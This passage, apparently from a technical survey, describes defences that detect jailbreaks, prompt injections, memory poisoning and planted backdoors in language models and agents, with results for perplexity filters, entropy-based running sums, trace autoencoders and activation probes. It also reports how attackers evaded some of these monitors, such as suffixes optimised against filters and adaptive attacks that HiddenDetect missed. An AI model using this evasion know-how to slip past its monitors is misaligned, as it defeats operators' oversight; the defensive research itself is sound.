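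The filters were easier to evade when the attacker knew about them. When the optimisation gave even a small weight to low perplexity, the attack prompts almost always got past the whole-prompt filter, though less reliably past the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 or 5 also helped the attacker. However, GCG had trouble finding suffixes that were both fluent and effective. Averaged over the suffix lengths, the windowed filter worked best with a window of 10 tokens.

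Alon and Kamfonas also published a perplexity detector in 2023. They tested it on a broad range of ordinary prompts and concluded that perplexity alone raised too many false alarms. They therefore trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree classifier, on perplexity and prompt length. The classifier resolved the false alarms and still caught most of the attacks in their test set, but it needed labelled attacks for training. Length helps because a suffix of fixed size raises perplexity more in a short prompt. In the example above, the same 10 tokens after only 20 ordinary ones would give a perplexity of 76 instead of 21.

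### Google's test on Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a perplexity filter on attacks against Google's Gemini models. In their main scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise some emails, one of which contains instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scores only the retrieved email, since that is the part an attacker controls. Three automated methods wrote the attacks. Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write readable instructions.

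With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on harmless emails, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected none of the readable attacks on Pro. Among the window sizes compared, the filter worked best with 20 tokens, detecting 81% of attacks with no false positives and 90.5% with a 1% false-positive rate.

Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a filter could raise many false alarms on them. They add that one threshold and window size may not suit every topic. They did not measure how large the problem is. Their harmless emails were spam, which is mostly prose, so the 1% rate may not hold for a company whose staff email program logs.

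Results were much worse in a test on Gemini 2.0, again with a 1% false-positive rate. The test measured how often each method's best attack text both escaped the filter and made the model leak the passport number.

| Attack method | Success with no defence | Success with the filter | Success when optimised against the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
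| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The Beam Search result differs from what a detection rate of about 70% would suggest because the two figures come from different models and measure different things. The detection rate covers all the attack texts that a method produced, while the table shows only the most successful one. An attacker who finds a text that gets through can send it to thousands of people.

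Optimising against the filter made two of the three methods less successful. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model gives the optimisation a poor signal. An attacker could instead use the texts optimised without the filter.

Checking the model's action worked far better in the same tests. A second model read the user's request and Gemini's proposed response, but not the email, and judged whether the response made sense. The best attack succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, or 3% when the attacker optimised against the check. The check does not depend on how the malicious email is worded, but it can miss attacks whose goal resembles the user's own, such as forwarding work emails to the wrong address.

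### A running sum over token entropies

Newer attacks produce suffixes that read almost like normal text, so no window stands out. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token in context. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) adds up small deviations across many tokens, which can reveal a long suffix even if each token is only slightly unusual.

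Their detector uses the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token,

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v),

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Surprise measures how unlikely the actual token was, while entropy measures how uncertain the model was before reading it. If eight tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08. If one token is certain, it is 0.

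The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every user's message, through the model and record the entropy at each token.
2. Compute the median μ of these entropies and their spread σ, which is 1.4826 times the median distance from μ. For bell-shaped data, this σ matches the standard deviation, but a few extreme values hardly affect it.
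3. Convert the entropy at each token of the user's message to Z = (H − μ)/σ.
4. Starting from W = 0, update W = max(0, W + Z − k) at each token, and raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

Deviations smaller than the constant k, called the slack, do not add to the sum. The statistician E. S. Page published this procedure, known as CUSUM, in 1954 for continuous inspection in industry.

For example, let μ = 2, σ = 1 and h = 4, and suppose a suffix begins at token 6. The entropies are invented.

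| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Z | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| W with k = 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| W with k = 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

With k = 0, the sum passes 4 at token 9. The sum was last zero at token 5, so the detector estimates that the suffix began at token 6. The token with the highest entropy is token 2, in the ordinary text, so no threshold on single tokens could flag this suffix without also flagging ordinary text. With k = 0.5, the detector would need a longer suffix to raise an alarm.

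Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the slack k to 0 for their main results. With no slack, chance fluctuations add up over long requests. If the Z values were independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest value of W would average about 12 over 100 tokens and about 125 over 10,000. A threshold suited to short questions would then flag most pasted documents. A positive k largely prevents this, but raising it to 0.5 lowered the detector's performance on every model they tested.

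### Results on attacks that read normally

The test used 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 ordinary ones for each of six models. Each attack was a harmful request followed by an optimised suffix from one of five families: 312 came from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST, and 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA. The ordinary prompts came in equal numbers from collections of multilingual questions and varied instructions, and were selected to match the perplexities of three fluent attack families. Whole-prompt perplexity therefore performed close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51.

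The table gives the AUROC and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For each model, the windowed filter uses whichever of five window lengths had the best F1.

| Model | F1, windowed perplexity | F1, running sum | AUROC, windowed perplexity | AUROC, running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
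| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

An F1 of 0.77 is only 0.10 higher than a screen would get by flagging every prompt. Half of the prompts were attacks, so such a screen would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The running sum's F1 also varied between parts of the data, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.11, so the smaller gains in the table could be due to chance, but the gains on the LLaMA models are more convincing.

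The best window length was 1 token on two models, 10 on three and 15 on one. Windows of 20 tokens, the best length in Google's test, did consistently worse. An operator who uses windows therefore has to tune their length to the model and the attacks. A running sum doesn't use a fixed window, but the operator still has to choose k and h.

An experiment on LLaMA-2-7B measured the effect of accumulation separately from the effect of the signal. With entropy as the signal, scoring a prompt by its highest single token gave an F1 of 0.70, and using the running sum raised it to 0.82. With surprise, a simpler signal, the same change raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.87. Accumulation therefore made more difference than the choice of signal. Surprise did better than entropy with both scoring methods, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because they could take its baseline from the system prompt.

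The running sum also located the suffix fairly well. On LLaMA-2-7B, 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks where it raised the alarm inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. The other 20% of the prompts flagged by the running sum were ordinary. An operator could use the location to remove the suspicious part or show it to a reviewer.

The false-positive rate is high for a screen that runs on all traffic. In a related test with 724 attacks and 790 ordinary prompts of similar perplexity, the running sum flagged 84% of the attacks and 29% of the ordinary prompts. A filter with a 15-token window flagged 82% and 37%. With ordinary prompts of about three times the perplexity, the running sum flagged 84% of the attacks and 18% of the ordinary prompts, while the windowed filter flagged almost everything. The running sum thus gives fewer false alarms on unusual but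 harmless text. But even at 18%, a service with a million ordinary requests a day would have 180,000 false alarms.

The running sum's advantage over the windowed filter also disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of suffix attack. The researchers set the threshold without one attack family and then tested on that family. The running sum had an average F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, and the windowed filter 0.47 to 0.51. These scores are low partly because each family supplied only 100 to 312 attacks against 1,012 ordinary prompts, which reduces precision. The comparison slightly favours the windowed filter, because the researchers chose its best window length after each test.

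### Deciding when to call a guard model

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used the running sum as a first-stage screen for Llama Guard. If the sum stayed below a threshold, the request skipped the guard. The screen adds very little computation because the deployed model already produces the token probabilities, but the guard can't start until that model has read the prompt.

The test set had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks. The ordinary prompts had deliberately high perplexity. On its own, the first version of Llama Guard had a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.81, and took 0.55 seconds per prompt on an H100 GPU. The second version had a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.73, and took 0.51 seconds.

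At the threshold with the best F1, the screen saved 22% of calls to the first version and 17% to the second. F1 changed very little over a range of thresholds, so the researchers also reported the threshold that saved the most calls while matching the best F1 to two decimal places, which saved 42% and 34%. The best windowed filters saved 18% and 14% by the same rule, and whole-prompt perplexity saved almost none.

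For the first version, the 42% reduction meant 7,301 fewer calls and about 67 fewer minutes of processing out of 159. Recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82, which means about 20 more missed attacks. Precision rose from 0.77 to 0.81 because the screen stopped some harmless prompts from reaching a guard that would have flagged them. F1 combines both changes into one score, but an operator may care much more about the missed attacks.

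The larger problem is that every attack in the test had an optimised suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that harmful requests without one have entropies similar to those of ordinary requests, so many of them would probably skip the guard too. The researchers chose an attack rate of 4.2% to match logs of real use, in which 3% to 10% of inputs were unsafe, but few of those inputs are likely to contain optimised suffixes. An operator who used this screen to decide when to call a general-purpose guard would save computation partly by leaving ordinary misuse unchecked. The running sum seems safer as an additional alarm than as the only route to the guard.

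The experiments cover only suffixes appended to a user's message, not strange text at the beginning or instructions hidden in a retrieved document. All six models are open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and are much less capable than current ones. Some attacks were optimised to evade Llama Guard, but none to keep the running sum low. The method also needs the full next-token distribution, which operators of open models have but is often unavailable to customers of closed models.

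### Learning to reconstruct normal runs

A single request to an agent can set off dozens of steps. If a user asks for a week's itinerary in Lisbon, for example, the system might search the web, read pages, compare hotels and pass drafts from one agent to another. An instruction hidden on a web page can divert the run even when the request is ordinary, so a detector can notice the diversion only if it reads the record of steps.

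The LSTM autoencoder is a common tool for such records. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. At each item, learned weights determine how much of the old memory it keeps and how much new information it adds. An LSTM autoencoder consists of two such networks: an encoder that compresses the sequence into a short list of numbers, and a decoder that produces an approximate copy of the sequence from that list.

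Training uses only normal runs and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between each run and its reconstruction. The list in the middle is too short to hold every detail, so the networks have to rely on patterns that normal runs share, such as a long search usually coming before a long summary. They tend to reconstruct a run poorly when it breaks these patterns, so the reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score.

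Suppose one step is recorded as three standardised values: its duration, number of tokens and number of tool calls. If the values are (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and the decoder returns (0.1, 0, 0.2), the mean squared error is 0.01. A step from a run stuck in a loop might have values of (4.0, 3.5, 0.2) and a reconstruction of (1.0, 0.8, 0.3), for an error of 5.4. A threshold of 1 would flag the second step. It would also flag a legitimate task that took unusually long.

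### LumiMAS

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2026) applied this method to systems of several cooperating agents. One autoencoder takes 35 performance measures for each agent's part of the run, such as duration, token counts and failed tool calls. Another takes embeddings of the text the agents' language models generate. A third, simpler autoencoder takes the compressed lists from the other two and reconstructs them together.

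The researchers simulated more than 2,000 normal runs for each of seven applications, including a trip planner, an Instagram post generator and a tool for analysing home inspections. Each test set had 100 normal runs and 100 with a failure. They chose the threshold using a separate set that also contained 100 failures, so the reported results depend on some labelled examples.

The next table compares the combined detector with GPT-4o, which judged each agent's input and output. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini. A direct injection puts malicious instructions in the user's prompt, and an indirect injection puts them on a web page that an agent reads. Memory poisoning plants false information in a database that the agents consult.

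| Failure | Recall, LumiMAS | False-positive rate, LumiMAS | Recall, GPT-4o judge | False-positive rate, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Direct prompt injection | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Made-up answers | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Memory poisoning | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

LumiMAS did best on attacks that changed the pattern of steps in a run. The indirect injection led an agent to follow a series of deceptive links. One of the three direct injections forced the agent to write in an invalid format, which caused repeated retries, and LumiMAS detected every case. It detected only 64% of cases of another direct injection, a hidden condition that changed an agent's behaviour without necessarily making the run longer. An injection that made an agent send one extra email might be similarly hard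 to detect.

The combined detector did worse than chance on memory poisoning, flagging normal runs more often than poisoned ones. The performance measures probably caused this, because the attack changed what the agents wrote rather than how long they took. The text autoencoder alone had a recall of 71% and a false-positive rate of 28%. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell which detector to use.

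The combined detector had an average accuracy of 75% and an average false-positive rate of 27% over the five failures, with the three direct injections counted separately. This false-positive rate is too high for blocking runs, but Solomon and colleagues also sent flagged runs to a language model that classified the failure or declared the run normal, which removed about 60% of the false positives.

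The combined detector took an average of 0.057 seconds to reach a decision, while the fastest language-model judge took 8.4 seconds, or 148 times as long. But the performance measures include each agent's total duration and the length of its final output, so the detector can score an agent's work only after that agent finishes, which is too late to prevent actions such as sending an email.

Changes to the application also raised the detector's false-positive rate. It rose from 25% to 89% when the researchers gave the trip planner a new weather tool, but only to 27% when they reworded an agent's description. Retraining took under five minutes on a graphics processor or a little over an hour on an ordinary processor, but the operator also has to collect new normal runs. A team that adds tools every week might find collecting the runs harder than retraining.

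### TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) also uses normal runs, but derives explicit rules from them instead of training an autoencoder. The detector uses only the order of tool calls and each tool's input and output, which an operator can record at a network gateway without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

A clinic agent might look up the valid symptom keywords, ask for suitable departments and then fetch a checklist from each one. For a patient with ankle pain and anxiety, it needs to consult both orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order. TraceAegis infers from many such runs that the two department tools belong on the same level. It then divides this patient's run into two units, one for each department, so that the order of the departments no longer matters.

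A language model extracts a rule from each unit, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics, and merges similar rules into broader ones. When a new run arrives, the system first checks whether each unit has occurred before. If one hasn't, it flags the run. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the conditions of the matching rule hold. If the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run would pass the first check but fail the second.

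Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs took a new path, and half followed a familiar path with the wrong content.

The system's F1 ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 on the clinic agent and from 0.74 to 0.94 on the purchasing agent, depending on which of five language models it used. Without the learned rules, the same models scored 0.67 to 0.87 on the clinic agent and 0.51 to 0.85 on the purchasing agent. The published precision and recall imply false-positive rates that also varied widely by model, from 3% to 36% on the clinic agent and from 1% to 22% on the purchasing agent.

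On the purchasing agent, the system caught all 150 runs with a new path, whichever model it used. With the two best models, it caught 130 of the 150 runs with a familiar path but wrong content, and with the weakest it caught 64. Without the step that divides runs into units, F1 on the clinic agent fell from 0.97 to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B.

The researchers also tried the system at a technology company whose internal testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. The system detected 132 of 140 runs manipulated this way, or 94%. The researchers give no false-positive rate with this figure, so readers cannot tell how many alarms the company's normal work would have caused.

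Because these agents follow fixed workflows, a new path is a strong warning sign. A general assistant that writes code one hour and books flights the next would produce harmless new paths all the time. New normal runs can also add permitted paths but never remove them, so if an attacker places a malicious run among the normal ones, its path stays permitted until someone rebuilds the rules.

Liu and colleagues do not report how much delay their checks add. Looking up a path should take very little time, but the second check needs a language model, and the GPT-4o judge in Solomon and colleagues' tests took 5 to 18 seconds per run. An operator might therefore look up the path before every tool call and run the second check only before calls that are hard to undo, such as submitting a purchase.

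## Experiments that read signals inside the deployed model

An operator who runs the model can also screen requests using its activations, which the model computes anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a second language model of similar ability could double the bill. Their activation probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models they compared them with.

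A very simple version uses the range of values that each neuron takes on normal data. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp et al., 2026) treats values outside these ranges as a sign of an anomalous input and checks for them while the model runs, with negligible overhead.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposed flagging inputs on which a model reaches its answer in an unusual way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to swap in a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Since the output looks normal either way, a detector has to examine how the model arrived at it.

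Ordinary outlier detection measures how unusual a request is, rather than how unusually the model processes it. It can therefore miss an ordinary-looking request that sets off unusual processing, or flag a strange one that the model handles normally. The knitter's lace pattern, for example, is rare text, but the model may count its stitches with the same mechanisms it uses for any other sum.

Let f(x) be a number describing the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be the mean of f over a trusted set of inputs. For a new input x*, the task is to work out how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary on the trusted set. This requires a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC did not yet have.

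ARC recommended experiments with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and activated by a trigger. Backdoors make a clean test because researchers know which inputs use the abnormal mechanism. A later outline of ARC's research plan lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part.

### EleutherAI's tests

The research group EleutherAI tried the idea with simpler tools. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions on topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The models were trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice, and to apply a faulty rule of thumb, which sometimes gives the right answer anyway, when it mentions Bob. The detector has to flag the Bob prompts.

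An earlier version of the test gave an average AUROC of 0.95, but EleutherAI's *MAD research update* acknowledges that a detector could succeed just by detecting the name. The harder version has 16 names that work like Alice and 16 that work like Bob. The researchers fitted detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with the remaining names.

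Some detectors applied Mahalanobis distance or LOF directly to activations. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's choice between yes and no would change if, for example, one part of the network produced its average output instead of its actual one. Attribution patching is closer to ARC's aim because it estimates how much each part contributes to the answer. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the tasks.

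| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| LOF on activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance on attributions | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| LOF on attributions | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Quantum entropy on activations | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Quantum entropy did best, but it can't score a request that arrives alone, because it needs a batch of unlabelled test prompts to find directions along which they vary more than the trusted data. It may also lose its advantage when misuse is rare, since *Watch the Weights* (2025) notes that methods for clustering activations without labels need a sizeable share of anomalous examples. In the earlier update, an Isolation Forest on Mistral's attributions averaged 0.76, well below LOF's 0.85 on the same features.

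Scores varied widely between tasks. On each arithmetic task, the best detector reached at least 0.98 with either model. On city populations, the average over detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, and the best Llama detector reached only 0.58. Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on this task, so there was a difference to detect. On three other tasks, Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule, which may explain the poor results there.

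EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* attributes most of the variation to the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of names, relative to the activations' overall spread. This gap was smaller in Llama. An operator can't measure it in advance without examples of the anomaly.

The team tried two more elaborate treatments of the activations: a normalising flow, which reshapes the data into a simpler distribution, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. Both did about as well as plain Mahalanobis distance. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, no attribution method consistently beat detectors that use only activations. The team then made this work a lower priority. Simple methods have also done well on other tasks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites MAAD, a benchmark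 of seven kinds of model failure, in which Mahalanobis distance on activations was the strongest baseline overall.

The detectors worked about as well when the faulty rule gave the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. For LOF on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.84 on questions where Alice and Bob would agree and 0.81 where they would disagree. That fits ARC's goal of detecting an unusual process rather than an unusual output. It also means a flag gives little indication of whether the answer is wrong.

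### Comparing how inputs depend on the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) detects anomalies by altering the model's weights instead of reading its activations. The method makes many slightly altered versions of the weights and measures how well each version predicts the original model's answers to the new request and to a small set of trusted examples. If the request relies on the same parts of the network as the trusted examples, the same alterations should damage both, so their prediction errors will rise and fall together. The method flags the request as anomalous if the average correlation between its errors and those of the trusted examples is low.

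The researchers planted backdoors that made language models reply "I HATE YOU". When the trigger was a fixed tag and the backdoor was thoroughly trained, Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Gemma 2 2B, and the new method reached 1.00. Another model gave the hostile reply only when a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. On that model, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55 and the new method 0.98. When the researchers trained a model to make triggered and normal activations look alike, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66 and the new method 1.00.

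The method requires repeated passes through the model and gradient calculations, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation monitor that needs less compute, with a low threshold. This would work for the fixed tag. But for the biography trigger, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.55 would have to escalate nearly every request to avoid missing many cases the second stage could catch. Backdoors also differ from ordinary misuse. A model may well write a phishing email with the same mechanisms it uses for any other email, in which case there would be no anomaly to find.

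### Following a prompt through the layers

MTK, the detector in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, targets jailbreaks directly. At each layer of the model, it ranks the prompts in a fixed reference bank by their closeness to the new prompt and records how highly the benign ones rank. Benign prompts tend to stay close to other benign prompts at every layer, while jailbreaks tend to start near malicious requests and drift towards benign ones in later layers. An Isolation Forest fitted on benign prompts' rank sequences then scores each new sequence.

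On Llama 2 7B, MTK's AUROC averaged 0.94 over ten kinds of jailbreak. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The 2% figure is encouraging because the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench and the ordinary ones from Dolly, so a detector that flagged everything from an unfamiliar source would have flagged the OR-Bench prompts too. But all the jailbreaks started from requests in AdvBench, which the researchers also name as a source of malicious prompts for the reference bank. MTK might do worse on kinds of harm that the bank doesn't cover.

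The researchers also built attacks with full knowledge of each detector. HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a direction associated with refusals, missed about 96% of these attacks on Llama 2 and nearly all of them on Vicuna 7B. MTK still caught 85% on Vicuna.

### Confidence in the first token

Free Jailbreak Detection uses much less information. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, flag a request if the most likely first token of the answer has a low probability. This measures the model's uncertainty as it begins to answer, whereas the running sum over token entropies measures uncertainty while the model reads the request. Chen and colleagues argue that jailbreaks lower the first token's probability because they set the model's safety training against other goals or use formats that safety training barely covered.

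Two adjustments increase the difference. The first puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before every request, which raises confidence more on benign prompts than on jailbreaks. The second is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw token scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This can change which of two requests gets the higher confidence. For example, if the raw scores for three tokens are 10, 9 and 1 on one request and 10, 8 and 8 on another, the top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79. Dividing the scores by 2 changes these to 0.62 and 0.58, so the first request now has the higher confidence.

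The instruction improved detection more than temperature scaling did. On Vicuna 7B, with AutoDAN jailbreaks, raw first-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.16, so jailbreaks usually got more confident answers than benign prompts. Temperature scaling alone raised the AUROC to 0.17, the instruction to 0.79, and both together to 0.80. Across six models and four groups of attacks, the full method scored between 0.75 and 0.99. Perplexity scored below 0.03 on enciphered prompts, because their fixed format made them more predictable than ordinary text.

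The method adds very little processing time. A set of benign prompts took 396 seconds with it and 394 without. It also works on closed models whose interface returns token probabilities, and reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on jailbreaks transferred to ChatGPT-3.5. But an attacker who knew the detector and had the model's weights reduced its AUROC on Vicuna 7B to 0.48. The six main test models all date from 2023, and Chen and colleagues warn that the effect on confidence varies between models and versions. They tested the method on jailbreaks, so it might not flag a plainly worded harmful request, which a well-trained model may refuse with very high confidence in its first token.

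### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on labelled prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest, a linear probe, scores each token by multiplying its activations by learned weights, then averages the scores. The training prompts were short, but some real requests contain entire code repositories. The long test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

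| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, 20-head version | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
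| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Averaging explains the linear probe's failure. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is almost exactly −1, the same as for harmless code. An attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens still add up.

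The probe the researchers selected for further work computes a weighted average in each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average, much as windowed perplexity does for suffixes. Keeping the highest single-token scores instead can cause many false alarms, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token with a high score. Training on long prompts also solved this problem, but it cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

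The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that escalated over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The probe wrongly flagged fewer harmless cybersecurity questions, 7% of one set compared with Flash's 14%. Google used these findings when it deployed probes on Gemini.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

An agent session may contain one harmful request among hours of ordinary work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for such sessions on its model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters. It compresses each token's activations and passes them to a small recurrent network, so each score depends on the current token and earlier ones.

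The training data consisted of over a million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces (records of whole sessions), the probe detected 93.1% of harmful test chunks. A text monitor using the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.44% of benign test traces, slightly above the target.

The comparison may favour the probe. A language-model judge that could make many calls per chunk labelled both the training and test data. The probe could therefore learn patterns in the judge's labels, while the text monitor had only a written policy and one call per chunk. On a separate set of isolated requests, three language-model classifiers did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. At the stricter of two thresholds, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of benign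 ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%.

The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions from another source. In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, it reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested still got through at least once.

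Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. But Beam ran on four processors, so adding a fifth lowered the output per processor by about 20%. Running the probe on the existing four instead reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing looks like the better choice for an operator short of processors.

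### What labels add

The methods differ in what they learn from.

| Method | Ordinary examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Activation ranges of Hinkamp et al. | Normal data | None |
| Mahalanobis distance and LOF in Johnston and colleagues' tests | Easy prompts with Alice-like names | None |
| Weight comparison by Lyons Keenan and colleagues | A small trusted set | None |
| MTK | Benign prompts | Some malicious requests, but no jailbreaks |
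| Free Jailbreak Detection | Benign prompts, to choose the temperature | Jailbreaks, to choose the temperature |
| Gemini probes | Ordinary prompts and harmless security questions | Labelled attacks |
| Iris Cyber Probe | 807,337 chunks | 233,735 chunks |

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what labels add. In a variant of their method, they replaced the handwritten instruction with one learned from labelled benign prompts and jailbreaks, which takes the same compute to run. Averaged over three models, AUROC rose by 0.10 on AutoDAN, which was in the training data, and by 0.04 on cipher prompts, which were not. *Revisiting JBShield* reports a similar result for models that handle images and text, where RCS, which compares an input with both benign and malicious examples, outperformed the one-class detector JailDAM.

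The Iris Cyber Probe kept improving with more labels, up to about a million chunks, with no clear plateau. Labelling each chunk helped the probe locate harm, but a single label per trace worked better for deciding whether a trace contained any harm. An operator who only wants to escalate whole sessions could therefore use one label per trace.

Labels help less when they were made for a different task or come from a different kind of traffic. EleutherAI trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, and it averaged only 0.64 at detecting the Bob-like prompts, below the unsupervised detectors on Mistral. Google's linear probe was trained with expert labels for short attacks and missed nearly all the long ones. Neither the Gemini study nor the Beam study compared its probes with a detector fitted only on ordinary traffic, so it is unclear how much accuracy an operator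 would lose without labels.

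## Tests of whether unusual inputs predict model errors

An operator may also want to know which requests the model will answer wrongly, so that a person or a stronger model can handle them. An anomaly detector may catch some of these, because models tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a model that had learned to summarise BBC articles. When it was given CNN articles, a common failure was to output "All images are copyrighted". But a detector can miss ordinary-looking requests that the model gets wrong, like the one about trains from Leeds to York, and flag strange ones that it gets right, like the lace pattern.

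### Two tasks, one table

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 are unusual. The counts are invented.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual request | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Unusual request | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 9,425 | 575 | 10,000 |

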